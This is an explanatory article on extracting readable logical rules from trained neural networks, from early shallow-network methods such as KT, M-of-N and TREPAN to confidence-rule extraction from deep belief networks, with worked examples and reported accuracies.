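# Extracting logical rules from deep belief networks and other deep networks

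## Rules, neural networks and the extraction methods made for shallow networks

Rule extraction turns a trained neural network into logical rules that a person can read and check. A network learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, often millions, but the numbers alone do not explain its answers. A rule such as "if the temperature is high and the pressure is not low, open the valve" shows the reason for its answer. Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s, mostly for networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output. Deep networks have many such layers, and researchers disagree about how to handle them. Some extract rules from one layer at a time, and others merge the rules of all layers into a single set. Some have given up on rule extraction for deep networks, while others train networks in special ways that make rules easier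 to extract.

The practical motive for extracting rules is an old worry that a model can make correct predictions for bad reasons. Odense (2019), in *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, retells the case of a model that predicted patients' survival to help hospitals decide whom to discharge. The model rated one particularly deadly combination of symptoms as safe, because hospitals had rushed patients with those symptoms to emergency care and they survived unusually often in the records. Test data from the same records would not expose the mistake, but a doctor who read the rule would see it at once.

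### Neurons, layers and deep belief networks

A neuron in a neural network multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. An activation function then turns the total into the neuron's output, or activation. The oldest activation function, the step function, outputs 1 (active) if the total is zero or more and 0 (inactive) otherwise. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), smooths the step into a curve from 0 to 1. The rectified linear function leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Many older papers use a threshold, which is the bias with its sign reversed. For example, a step neuron with bias −1 has a threshold of 1, so it becomes active when its weighted inputs add up to 1 or more.

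Neurons come in layers. The input layer holds the data, the output layer holds the answer, and any layers between them are called hidden layers. Without a hidden layer, a network can only separate its classes by a straight boundary, so it cannot compute even the "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. With one hidden layer and enough neurons, it can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs. Further layers add little to what a network can represent in principle, but they seem to let it represent many functions with fewer neurons. The proofs Odense cites for this hold only under certain conditions.

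The usual training method, backpropagation, measures the error at the output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The computation was too hard for wide use in deep networks until 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues found a way to choose good starting values for the weights.

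Deep belief networks are built from restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs). An RBM has a visible layer, which holds the data, and a hidden layer. Connections run only between the two layers, and each has the same weight in both directions. The neurons are binary and random: given a pattern v on the visible layer, hidden neuron j is active with probability σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ), and the visible neurons depend on the hidden ones in the same way. An RBM thus defines a probability for every pattern of activity, and training adjusts the weights to make the patterns in the data more probable. The ideal update raises the weight between two neurons if they are active together more often in the data than in the patterns the RBM generates by itself, and lowers it if they are active together less often. Calculating how often they are active together in the generated patterns requires a sum over exponentially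 many patterns, so practitioners estimate it from a short round of sampling, a method called contrastive divergence.

A deep belief network (DBN) is a stack of RBMs trained one at a time. The first is trained on the data, and each later one is trained on the hidden activity of the RBM before it. This stage uses no labels. A stacked autoencoder is built the same way from autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input through one hidden layer, so that layer must encode enough information to reconstruct the data.

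The designer then fine-tunes the network by adding an output layer, usually a softmax layer, which turns its totals into one probability per class, and training the whole stack by backpropagation on labelled examples. Until this point, each pair of neighbouring layers is an RBM or an autoencoder fitted to the layer beneath. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights to improve classification, and nothing in the procedure keeps a layer a good model of the one below. Rules read from the RBMs before fine-tuning may therefore misdescribe the final network.

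DBNs are no longer a leading architecture. According to Odense, deep learning had stopped relying on this kind of pre-training by 2019, because rectified linear neurons, better hardware and a series of smaller refinements had made it unnecessary. By then, convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position of an image, led in computer vision. Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, have since come to dominate much of the field. DBNs still matter to rule extraction because their binary neurons and separately trained layers bring them closer to logic than most deep networks.

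### Literals, rules and their length

Propositions, which are statements that are true or false, connect networks to logic. Here a proposition is usually "this neuron is active". A literal is a proposition or its negation. A rule states that one proposition, the head, holds if a combination of literals, the body, holds. Some rules state that the head holds if and only if the body does. In the simplest rules, the body is a conjunction, such as "B and not C". Confidence rules, which have a special link to RBMs, attach a real number to such a conjunction.

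One conjunction is seldom enough to express a rule, but a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF) can list several as alternatives, for instance "(B and C) or (B and D) or (C and D)". Every formula of propositional logic can be written in DNF, and the length of the DNF is a measure of how complex the rule is.

The example requires at least two of B, C and D to be true, which can be written more briefly as 2-of-{B, C, D}. In an M-of-N rule, the body holds when at least M of its N literals are true. The body replaces one conjunction for each way of choosing M literals from N, so a 5-of-10 body replaces 252 conjunctions. But Odense doubts that a person could easily understand a 37-of-106 rule, and therefore measures the complexity of M-of-N rules by their DNF.

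Most neurons have continuous activations, such as 0.37, but a logical description needs propositions that are true or false. A threshold, called a split, turns an activation into a proposition such as "this neuron's activation is above 0.4". Activations of 0.41 and 0.95 both satisfy this proposition, so the description omits any difference in how they affect the network. Using more splits per neuron preserves more of these differences but requires more propositions and longer rules.

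Two numbers measure the quality of a set of rules. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the rules and the network give the same answer. The accuracy gap is the network's accuracy on test data minus that of its rules. Rules with low fidelity can still have a small accuracy gap, because they may be right where they disagree with the network. Odense points out that even rules with perfect fidelity can reach the network's conclusions by different reasoning, which matters when the reasoning itself is at issue, as in a court case.

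### What a single neuron can express

Odense illustrates the limits of M-of-N rules with a neuron that has three binary inputs, weights 2, 0.6 and 0.6, and bias −1. If only x₁ is true, the total is 2 − 1 = 1 and the neuron is active. If only x₂ or only x₃ is true, the total is −0.4 and it is inactive. If both x₂ and x₃ are true, the total is 0.2 and it is active. If no input is true, the total is −1 and it is inactive. The neuron therefore computes "x₁, or x₂ and x₃".

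No M-of-N rule can express this neuron's behaviour. All three inputs affect the output, so all three must appear in the rule, and none can be negated, because making an input true never switches the neuron off. Of the three remaining candidates, 1-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃} is wrong when only x₂ is true, and 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃} and 3-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃} are wrong when only x₁ is true. They fail because an M-of-N rule weights every literal equally, while this neuron gives x₁ more than three times the weight of the others.

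Conversely, a single neuron can compute any M-of-N rule, with weights of 1 for plain literals and −1 for negated ones, and a bias of −M plus the number of negated literals. The forms of description therefore increase strictly in expressive power from conjunctions to M-of-N rules, then to single neurons, and finally to the full set of propositional formulas, which includes some, such as exclusive or, that no single neuron can compute. A conjunction is an N-of-N rule and a disjunction is a 1-of-N rule, so M-of-N rules can express any propositional formula when they are layered, with the heads of some rules serving as literals in others. An exact translation of a binary network into rules therefore exists, but it is hard to find one and to keep it short enough to read.

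### Inside the network or outside it

*Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) introduced the standard classification of rule extraction methods. Its criteria, as listed in the web guide *Understanding the data*, include the expressive power of the rules, their quality (accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility, consistency) and the method's "translucency", meaning how much it uses the network's internals. Methods are usually named for their translucency. Decompositional methods describe the hidden neurons using their weights or recorded activations, then combine the descriptions. Pedagogical methods use only the network's inputs and outputs, and eclectic methods mix the two approaches.

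A pedagogical method works on any model, but the rules it returns need not resemble the model's internal computation. A decompositional method stays closer to that computation but has to handle all of it.

### Reading rules from weights

Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, presented one of the first decompositional methods, an algorithm called KT, and successfully applied it to detecting wind shear with infrared sensors. For each neuron, KT searches for combinations of inputs that are enough to activate it. It produces confirming rules, for when a conclusion holds, and disconfirming rules, for when it does not.

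Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, describe their own implementation of the search in detail. They assume that every neuron's activation is close to 0 or 1, so that a connection carries either its full weight or nothing. The search looks for sets of incoming weights that, added to the bias, guarantee a total above zero whatever the other inputs do. It tries single connections first, then pairs, then triples, and finally deletes every rule that a more general one covers. Because activations are never negative, an input with a negative weight can enter a rule only as a negated literal, which considerably reduces the number of combinations to try. The search gives an exact result for the three-weight neuron. It first accepts x₁ and rejects x₂ and x₃ singly, then accepts x₂ with x₃ and drops the other pairs because x₁ already covers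 them.

It is also an easy case. The number of subsets doubles with each additional input, so every practical version limits the search. Saito and Nakano's 1988 system allowed at most four literals per rule and still produced more than 400 rules for one of 23 output neurons. Towell and Shavlik capped the number of subsets their program could collect per neuron and obtained about 300 rules from each of the two networks they studied. Fu (1994), in *Rule generation from neural networks*, later formally proved that an interpretation algorithm of this type is sound, meaning that the rules it produces are true of the network, but soundness does not limit how many rules it produces.

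Looking at such output, Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of the conjunctions were fragments of a single statement. In one of their examples a neuron has equal weights from B, C and D and the same weight with a minus sign from E. The subset search returns four rules for it, which together say no more than 3-of-{B, C, D, not E}. Their M-of-N method goes after such statements directly, on the idea that connections of similar weight are interchangeable. It has six steps:

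1. Group the incoming connections of each neuron by weight, merging the two closest groups again and again until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
2. Replace every weight in a group by the group's average.
3. Discard groups that cannot change whether the neuron is active, and then groups that make no difference on any training example.
4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, with a steeper activation function that is closer to a step.
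5. Write each neuron as a rule with weighted literals and a threshold.
6. Where possible, rewrite that rule as M-of-N rules without weights.

In their worked example, a neuron has seven connections, which fall into a group of four with average weight 1.1 and a group of three with average weight 6.1. Two heavy connections are enough to activate the neuron, but one heavy connection with all four light ones is not. The light connections therefore never affect the result, so the method drops them and keeps a 2-of-3 rule. Step six can also produce several rules for one neuron. Suppose A holds when 5.1 times the number of true literals among B, C, D and E plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z exceeds 10. The method then writes three rules, under which A holds if at least two of the first group are true, if at least one of the first group and two of the second are true, or if X, Y and Z are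 all true. The three-weight neuron would become two rules, "x₁" and "2-of-{x₂, x₃}", so the method gets around the limits of a single M-of-N rule by using several. If a neuron would need more than five rules, the method keeps the weighted rule instead. The running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per neuron, whereas that of the subset search grows exponentially.

The tests used two problems from molecular biology. One was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, from 57 nucleotides encoded as 228 binary inputs. The other was to find splice junctions, the borders between the parts of a sequence that the cell keeps and the parts it cuts out. The M-of-N rules matched the promoter network on 99 percent of the training examples and the splice-junction network on 93 percent, compared with 87 and 86 percent for the subset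 search. The accuracy of the M-of-N rules on test data did not differ significantly from that of the networks. The M-of-N method extracted nine rules, some still with weights, from a promoter network of about 3,000 connections, while the subset search produced 322 rules with 1,582 literals.

When the splice-junction network classified an example correctly, the M-of-N rules agreed with it 95 percent of the time. When it was wrong, they agreed only 31 percent of the time, and for promoters only 10 percent. The rules thus reproduced the networks' correct answers much better than their errors, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find a network's faults. Towell and Shavlik also saw a benefit, because extraction removes many small weights that fit accidents of the training data. In all but one of their tests on artificial problems with a known solution, the rules matched the solution after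 fewer training examples than the network itself needed.

Towell and Shavlik used a program called KBANN to build each network from rules that biologists had already written down, with a neuron for every concept in those rules. Training then corrected the weights. Some of the networks had several layers, but each hidden neuron began with a name and a meaning, and the extraction method assumes that training leaves the meaning roughly intact. They list the need for such a network first among the method's limitations.

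### Proving rules instead of compiling them

Most networks start from random weights and learn a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun argued that translating such a network into rules one neuron at a time makes little sense, because single neurons do not stand for clear logical entities. His alternative, validity interval analysis, tests a proposed rule against the whole network.

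The analysis works by contradiction. Suppose the conjecture is that all inputs within certain ranges belong to class C. Each neuron is given an interval for its activation. The inputs get the conjectured ranges, the output gets the range that would mean "not C", and the other neurons get 0 to 1. Inverting the activation function converts a neuron's interval into bounds on its weighted total. Since that total is a linear function of the layer below, linear programming can tighten the intervals by finding the smallest and largest values still possible for each neuron. A forward pass narrows the intervals of higher layers, a backward pass narrows those of lower layers, and the two repeat. Intervals can only shrink, and if one becomes empty, no input in the conjectured ranges leads to "not C", which proves the rule.

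The three-weight neuron gives a small example. Suppose its inputs can be any real numbers from 0 to 1, and the conjecture is that the total is positive whenever x₁ is at least 0.6. Under that condition, the smallest total is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2, which occurs when x₁ is 0.6 and x₂ and x₃ are zero. The total therefore can't be zero or less, so the rule holds for all real-valued inputs in this range, without rounding them to true or false.

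Thrun generated conjectures by starting from single examples, for which the rule is trivially true, and widening the ranges as long as the proof went through. The test case was a network with five hidden neurons that modelled a robot arm with five joints, and the rules were meant to separate safe joint positions from those that would drive the arm into its table. One rule needed only upper limits on two joint angles and covered 17.1 percent of all positions. On average, the first 10 rules covered 30.2 percent of the space, the first 100 covered 47.8 percent, the first 1,000 covered 61.6 percent, and 10,000 rules reached 84.4 percent. The border between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of boxes can fill the space on either side. Each rule is proven correct, but the rule set is too long for anyone to read in full. The method can also miss correct rules, because it handles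 one layer of weights at a time and its intervals come out wider than necessary. Thrun wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rule sets exist for arbitrary networks.

Odense classifies validity interval analysis as a pedagogical method because its rules relate inputs to outputs. But the method needs the network's weights at every step, so the boundaries of the 1995 classification are not sharp.

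Garcez, Broda and Gabbay (2001), in *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks*, sought guarantees in a different way, by using an ordering among input patterns to guide the search. In the three-weight neuron, for example, making another input true can only raise the total. Since x₁ alone activates the neuron, so does every pattern that contains x₁; since x₂ alone does not, neither does the empty pattern. Testing x₁, x₂ and x₃ singly and then x₂ with x₃ therefore settles all eight patterns in four queries. They define pruning rules that use such an ordering to skip parts of the search, and simplification rules that shorten the result. For networks they call regular, they prove the algorithm sound and complete, meaning that every rule it gives is true of the network and that together the rules leave nothing out.

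Most networks are not regular, because their weights have conflicting effects. They always contain regular subnetworks, though, so the method applies the algorithm to each of these and combines the results in a way that preserves soundness. An earlier report on the same work, *Symbolic knowledge extraction from trained neural networks* (D'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay, 1998), states that this sacrifices completeness. In the general case, the rules are true of the network but may not cover everything it does. This loss occurs when the method splits a network into parts and recombines the results, which a deep network requires many times.

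### Questioning the network as a black box

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik present in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, extracts a decision tree from a network without examining the network's internals. It treats extraction as an ordinary learning problem in which the network labels the training examples. Each internal node of the tree tests the input, and each leaf gives a class.

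Ordinary tree learners have fewer examples to work with at deeper nodes, because each test divides the examples among its branches. TREPAN avoids this shortage by generating new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and using the network to classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each test. The tests are M-of-N expressions. The search for one starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping M the same or raising it by one, as long as the separation of the classes improves. TREPAN next expands the node with the most potential to increase fidelity, calculated as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those that the tree and network classify differently. It stops splitting a node that almost certainly contains a single class, and it stops growing the tree at a size limit, which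 was 15 internal nodes in the experiments.

Craven and Shavlik tested it on networks with at most one hidden layer and up to 40 hidden neurons, and compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard algorithm that learns decision trees directly from the data. All figures are percentages on test data.

| Data set | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
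| Heart disease | 84.5 | 81.8 | 71.0 | 94.1 |
| Promoters | 90.6 | 87.6 | 84.4 | 85.7 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.4 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 90.8 | 89.2 | 95.9 |

The accuracy gap is between 1.4 and 3 points, and the trees are small. The tree for protein-coding DNA has 10 internal nodes, compared with 155 for the C4.5 tree. On promoters, the tree agreed with the true labels more often than with the network, so it is the weakest of the four as a description of its network. A subtler problem is how TREPAN generates its queries. It draws each feature's value separately from that feature's own distribution, so some of the resulting inputs will be combinations that never occur in reality. This may do little harm for a table of medical measurements, but if the features are the pixels of a photograph, nearly all such inputs are noise.

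### What the shallow methods take for granted

TREPAN makes no demands on a network's architecture or training. The decompositional methods make several, and deep networks break most of them.

The most obvious assumption is that neurons are nearly binary. Towell and Shavlik considered it harmless because a designer can make the logistic function as steep as necessary. That works for someone who builds a network with extraction in mind. Rectified linear neurons, however, have no upper limit for their activations to approach, so the split between true and false values has to be found another way. CRED, a decompositional method from 2001, splits the activation values of hidden neurons and describes the splits with decision trees.

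Size is the next obstacle. The promoter network had 228 inputs, four for each position in the sequence, and the largest problem in the TREPAN tests had 64 features. A small grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels gives a network 784 inputs, and the first hidden layer can pass hundreds of values to the second. Each neuron in the second layer then poses a search problem as large as one of the biologists' entire networks.

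Tickle, Andrews and colleagues (1998) observed in *Truth will come to light* that most extraction techniques up to that time had dealt with feedforward networks, in which signals run one way from input to output, typically with at most one hidden layer. Fu presented KT as suitable for networks with several layers, and KBANN's networks had several, but those followed a hierarchy of concepts that people had written beforehand. The hidden neurons in a DBN have no predefined meanings. A rule for the third layer refers to second-layer neurons, which mean nothing to a reader until further rules explain them, and each of those rules may be slightly wrong. Thrun warned in 1995 that approximate extraction methods can accumulate errors in this way in deep networks.

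## The case for reading a stacked network one layer at a time

Thrun's warning about accumulating errors applies to any method that describes a deep network as a chain of layers. Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2018), in *Deep Logic Networks*, accept that risk for deep belief networks because each RBM in the stack learns from the activity of the layer below it, and the layers above do not influence its weights. A DBN is therefore a set of modules, so they propose translating each RBM into rules separately and then stacking the translations in the same order. The method never handles more than two layers of neurons at once, which should keep the computation manageable for large networks. They had presented earlier versions at workshops in 2012 and 2013, and Odense later built an extraction algorithm for DBNs on theirs.

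They also see an advantage in what an RBM learns. The older extraction methods worked on networks trained to predict one class variable. If such a network has learned to compute x₃ as the exclusive or of x₁ and x₂, the extracted rules will explain x₃ but won't show that x₁ is equally the exclusive or of x₂ and x₃. An RBM models all three variables together without singling one out as the target, so a user can extract the rules first and choose the target afterwards.

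The argument holds only if the layers do not change after layer-by-layer training. Tran and d'Avila Garcez do not fine-tune their models because "it can break the modularity", so their rules describe a DBN before fine-tuning rather than the finished classifier.

### From penalties to confidence values

The link between RBMs and logic is a quantity called energy. For visible neurons x and hidden neurons h, the energy is E = −Σᵢⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼhⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ − Σⱼ bⱼhⱼ, where the w are weights and the a and b are biases. The probability of a pattern is proportional to e^(−E), so patterns with lower energy are more probable.

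In 1995 Gadi Pinkas put logic into the same terms with penalty logic. Each formula has a numerical penalty, and the best assignment of truth values is the one with the lowest total penalty for the formulas it makes false. Tran (2016), in *Representation decomposition for knowledge extraction and sharing using restricted Boltzmann machines*, illustrates this with four conjunctions, one for each way in which z can be the exclusive or of x and y, each with a penalty of 1. If x is true and y is false, making z true satisfies one conjunction and gives a total penalty of 3, while making z false satisfies none and gives 4, so z should be true. Pinkas proved that a Boltzmann machine, the more general network in which any two neurons may connect, can represent every such set of formulas. When the hidden neurons are in the state that minimizes the network's energy, that energy equals the total penalty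 plus a constant, so finding the best assignment is the same problem as finding the lowest energy.

The reverse, extracting formulas from a trained network, is much harder. Formulas about the visible neurons alone require eliminating the hidden ones, and the computation needed to eliminate a single hidden neuron grows exponentially with the number of visible neurons connected to it. Keeping the hidden neurons gives a list of statements that each pair one visible neuron with one hidden neuron, so a reader would still have to work out how the visible neurons relate to each other.

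In 2011, Leo de Penning and colleagues instead extracted rules by sampling from their neural-symbolic cognitive agent, which used RBMs with added connections across time. The agent activates one hidden neuron, runs the network downwards, and adds each visible neuron to the rule, as a plain literal if its probability is above 0.5 and as a negated literal otherwise. In a driving simulator, its rules assessed drivers about as well as instructors did. But every rule includes every visible neuron, so a rule for a small image can have 784 literals. Watanabe and Inoue still used sampling for RBMs with connections across time in *Learning State Transition Rules from Hidden Layers of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2022). From videos of a bouncing ball, they obtained rules between hidden neurons at successive moments. In one rule, four active neurons make another active at the next step with probability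 0.87.

Tran and d'Avila Garcez keep the agent's format of one rule per hidden neuron and, like Pinkas, use the attached number for reasoning. A confidence rule has the form

c : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", ↔ means "if and only if", and c is the confidence value. Such a rule has an exact counterpart in an RBM, namely a hidden neuron with weights c, −c and c and bias −1.5c. If the body holds, the neuron's total is 2c − 1.5c = 0.5c. Any other input gives −0.5c or less. In general the bias is c times (ε minus the number of plain literals), for some ε between 0 and 1.

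Tran uses this correspondence to build an RBM from any DNF formula whose conjunctions exclude each other, with one hidden neuron per conjunction. The formula for exclusive or needs four hidden neurons. With c = 1 and ε = 0.5, the lowest energy the network can reach is −0.5 for the four assignments that make the formula true and 0 for the four that make it false. Every propositional formula has a DNF of this kind. Tran and d'Avila Garcez turned the construction into a reasoning system in *Logical Boltzmann Machines* (2021), and in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning and Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines* they prove that logical reasoning and energy minimisation are equivalent for such networks.

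These results show how to build a network from given rules. A trained RBM has weights of all sizes, and translating it exactly into rules would require a separate confidence rule for every possible pattern on the visible layer. The extraction algorithm therefore looks for the nearest RBM whose weights have the simple form.

### How the algorithm finds a rule

For each hidden neuron j, the algorithm replaces every weight wᵢⱼ with cⱼsᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is 1 if xᵢ appears in the rule unnegated, −1 if it appears negated, and 0 if it does not appear. The algorithm chooses these values to minimize the sum of squared differences, Σᵢ(wᵢⱼ − cⱼsᵢⱼ)².

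If the literals are fixed, setting the derivative with respect to cⱼ to zero gives cⱼ = Σᵢwᵢⱼsᵢⱼ / Σᵢsᵢⱼ². When each sᵢⱼ has the same sign as its weight, cⱼ is the average absolute weight of the literals in the rule.

Suppose that cⱼ is fixed. A literal with the same sign as its weight contributes (|wᵢⱼ| − cⱼ)² to the sum, one with the opposite sign contributes (|wᵢⱼ| + cⱼ)², and an omitted literal contributes wᵢⱼ². The opposite sign is never the best choice. Omitting the literal is at least as good as keeping it when wᵢⱼ² ≤ (|wᵢⱼ| − cⱼ)², which simplifies to |wᵢⱼ| ≤ cⱼ/2.

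The algorithm alternates between the two steps:

1. Put every input into the rule, plain if its weight is positive and negated if it is negative.
2. Set cⱼ to the average absolute weight of the literals in the rule.
3. Remove every literal whose absolute weight is at most half of cⱼ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until cⱼ stops changing.

For a neuron with weights 2, −1 and −0.5, the average magnitude is 3.5/3, or about 1.17, and half of that is 0.58. The third weight's magnitude is below this limit, so its literal is removed. The other two weights have an average magnitude of 1.5, and both exceed half of that, 0.75, so their literals stay. The result is 1.5 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂. Removing the literal lowers the sum of squares from 1.17 to 0.75.

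The loop always ends, because removing small weights raises the average, and a removed literal can never qualify again. Tran and d'Avila Garcez say the computation is proportional to I × J for I visible and J hidden neurons, the same as for one pass over the weights. An RBM with 784 visible and 500 hidden neurons has 392,000 weights, while a search through input combinations would have to cover 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations.

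The loop is fast, but it can stop before it reaches the best rule. For the neuron with weights 2, 0.6 and 0.6 from the previous section, the average is 1.07. All three weights exceed half of that, 0.53, so the loop keeps all three literals and returns 1.07 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃, with a sum of squares of 1.31. The rule 2 : h ↔ x₁ has a sum of only 0.72 and describes the neuron much better. With its bias of −1, the neuron computes "x₁, or x₂ and x₃", so "x₁" is wrong for one of the eight input patterns, while "x₁ and x₂ and x₃" is wrong for four.

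The algorithm treats all the literals it keeps as equally important, and its inventors knew that this loses information. Tran and d'Avila Garcez's *Knowledge Extraction from DBNs for Images* describes an earlier version that kept every literal and used the sum of the absolute weights as the confidence value. They called such rules partial models. They also presented complete models, which attach each weight to its literal. A complete model behaves very much like the network, but its rules are hard to visualise.

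### Reasoning with confidence values

Each proposition has a confidence between 0 and 1, which for an image can be the brightness of a pixel. A missing value counts as 0.5. Inference adds the values of the propositions that appear without negation in the body of a rule, subtracts the values of the negated ones, and multiplies the result by c. For the rule 1.5 : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂ ∧ x₃, with x₁ and x₃ certain and x₂ unknown, this gives 1.5 × (1 − 0.5 + 1) = 2.25. The logistic function then converts 2.25 to a confidence of about 0.90 for the head, h, which can serve as an input to the rules of the next layer.

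Tran and d'Avila Garcez (2014) tested rules extracted from single RBMs in *Low-cost Representation for Restricted Boltzmann Machines*. They trained one support vector machine, a standard classifier, on the outputs of 500 hidden neurons and another on confidence values computed from the extracted rules. With 10,000 training images of handwritten digits, test accuracy was 97.20 percent with the network's features and 97.24 percent with those from the rules. For handwritten letters, the figures were 94.85 and 94.71 percent. Rounding the weights of a single RBM layer evidently loses very little accuracy. The rules also need about 97 percent less memory, since a literal takes two bits and a weight takes 64.

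But this inference differs from ordinary logic because it adds up evidence, even though the confidence rule is written as a conjunction. If x₁ is true and both x₂ and x₃ are false, the body of the example rule is false, because it requires x₃ to be true. The sum is still 1.5, which the logistic function turns into 0.82. A bias of −1.5c would lower this value to 0.32, making the result more like that of a conjunction. The 2014 paper keeps the network's own biases in the sum, while the 2018 article omits them to simplify the presentation and notes that they are easy to add.

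Tran also describes a strictly logical way to use the rules. Given the known propositions, choose the value of the unknown one for which the satisfied rules have the highest total confidence. He tried it on an RBM with ten hidden neurons that had learned the truth table of exclusive or. Nine of the ten extracted rules match a line of the table, for example 7.355 : h₈ ↔ x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃. The tenth, ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ ¬x₃, is wrong, but its confidence value is only 0.158. Adding up the confidence values gives the correct answer in every case:

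| x₁ | x₂ | Total confidence if x₃ is true | Total confidence if x₃ is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | 11.408 |
| false | true | 7.842 | 0.158 |
| true | false | 9.335 | 0 |
| true | true | 0 | 7.355 |

The strict reading lost more accuracy on a larger problem. The car evaluation data set rates 1,728 cars as unacceptable, acceptable, good or very good from six properties such as price and safety. Some of the extracted rules are easy to understand, such as that a car is unacceptable if its safety is low or if it carries only two people. Yet the best rule set classified 80.25 percent of the training examples correctly, while the RBM classified 91.32 percent correctly. This 11-point gap arose in a single layer, on data with no noise and only six variables. The near-perfect results on images came from the graded arithmetic, so they are not evidence that the rules are accurate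 when read as strict conjunctions.

### Stacking the rules

For a whole DBN, the method applies the algorithm to each RBM in turn. Tran works through a small example with three inputs, three neurons in the first hidden layer (h), two in the second (g) and one output (y):

- First layer: 0.1 : h₁ ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₃, 0.2 : h₂ ↔ ¬x₁ ∧ x₂ ∧ x₃ and 0.3 : h₃ ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂
- Second layer: 0.15 : g₁ ↔ h₁ ∧ h₂ and 0.25 : g₂ ↔ h₂ ∧ h₃
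- Output: 0.5 : y ↔ g₁ ∧ ¬g₂

Inference runs up the list of rules, with the logistic function applied between layers. The approach is appealing because each rule is short and a reader can trace an answer back to the inputs.

Substituting the lower rules into the higher ones as ordinary logic produces contradictions, however. In the example, g₁ requires h₁ and h₂, so it requires x₁ to be both true and false. It can therefore never hold, and neither can y. Tran made up these weights to illustrate the algorithm, but the same problem occurs in the trained exclusive-or network when x₃ becomes the output. The rule for x₃ has ten literals in its body, including both h₁, which stands for x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, and h₃, which stands for ¬x₁ ∧ x₂. The 2014 paper gets readable rules from a similar network by linking each hidden neuron to the output separately, instead of using a single rule for the output, and by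 ignoring the confidence values. For instance, it derives "not z if neither x nor y" from "h₂ if neither x nor y" and "not z if h₂". The other neurons supply the remaining three lines of the truth table.

The theoretical link to logic is also weaker in a stack. Tran shows that a DBN built from rules can approximate a layered formula, but only if the confidence values are close to zero in the lower layers and very large at the top (10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰ in his example). Otherwise, a lower-layer rule that holds reduces the energy even when the whole formula is false. Ordinary training does nothing to produce this arrangement, so for trained DBNs the correspondence with logic motivates the method but is not guaranteed to hold.

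The top layer needs separate treatment when the network must choose exactly one of several classes. With a softmax layer of labels, the probability of class o given the input x is proportional to the product over all hidden neurons j of 1 + e^(Σᵢwᵢⱼxᵢ + uₒⱼ), where uₒⱼ is the weight between neuron j and class o. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the method writes one rule for each pair of a hidden neuron and a class, "the class is o if and only if hⱼ", with the confidence value e^(uₒⱼ). It scores each class by Σⱼ log(1 + αⱼe^(uₒⱼ)), where αⱼ is the normalised confidence of neuron j, and picks the class with the highest score. With 1,000 hidden neurons and ten classes, this gives 10,000 rules. A compact variant writes a single conjunction for each class, but it lost more accuracy on images.

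### The promoter experiment

Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested the method on the promoter problem that Towell and Shavlik had used. The data consist of 106 DNA sequences, half of them promoters. They trained five RBMs with only three hidden neurons, each on 96 sequences, and kept the other ten for testing. On average the rules classified 90 percent of the test sequences correctly. In one case the top of the hierarchy was as short as this:

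- 1.042 : promoter ↔ h₁ ∧ h₃
- 0.761 : ¬promoter ↔ ¬h₁ ∧ h₂ ∧ ¬h₃

For comparison, they quote 92.5 percent for the M-of-N method and nine correct answers out of ten for the method of Garcez, Broda and Gabbay. With ten test sequences, a single error changes accuracy by ten percentage points, so the figures show only that the methods are in the same range. A closer comparison would also be unfair because the methods were trained differently.

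A more systematic test used four divisions of the data, with between 10 and 60 test sequences, and 20 networks for each division. The rules' accuracy stayed close to the network's for both single RBMs and DBNs. Tran and d'Avila Garcez describe this as high fidelity, but they plotted the accuracy gap, which can be small even when fidelity is low. The promoter data also suit the method unusually well, since every input is 0 or 1 and three hidden neurons are enough. On images of handwritten digits, the rules from a deeper stack were about 15 points less accurate than the network.

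### Putting rules back into a network

A confidence rule has the same form as a hidden neuron, so rules can also be translated into a network. To insert the rule c : h ↔ x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, the designer adds a hidden neuron h with a weight of c from x₁ and −c from x₂. Each further level of rules becomes the next RBM in the stack. Extra hidden neurons with random weights let the network learn patterns the rules don't cover.

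An RBM uses each weight in both directions, but the rules only support reasoning from the input upwards, so the method gives the inserted neurons separate upward and downward weights. The upward weights keep the values from the rules, and the downward weights start at random. Contrastive divergence then trains the downward weights and all the connections of the extra neurons. KBANN also started from human knowledge, but it let backpropagation change everything afterwards.

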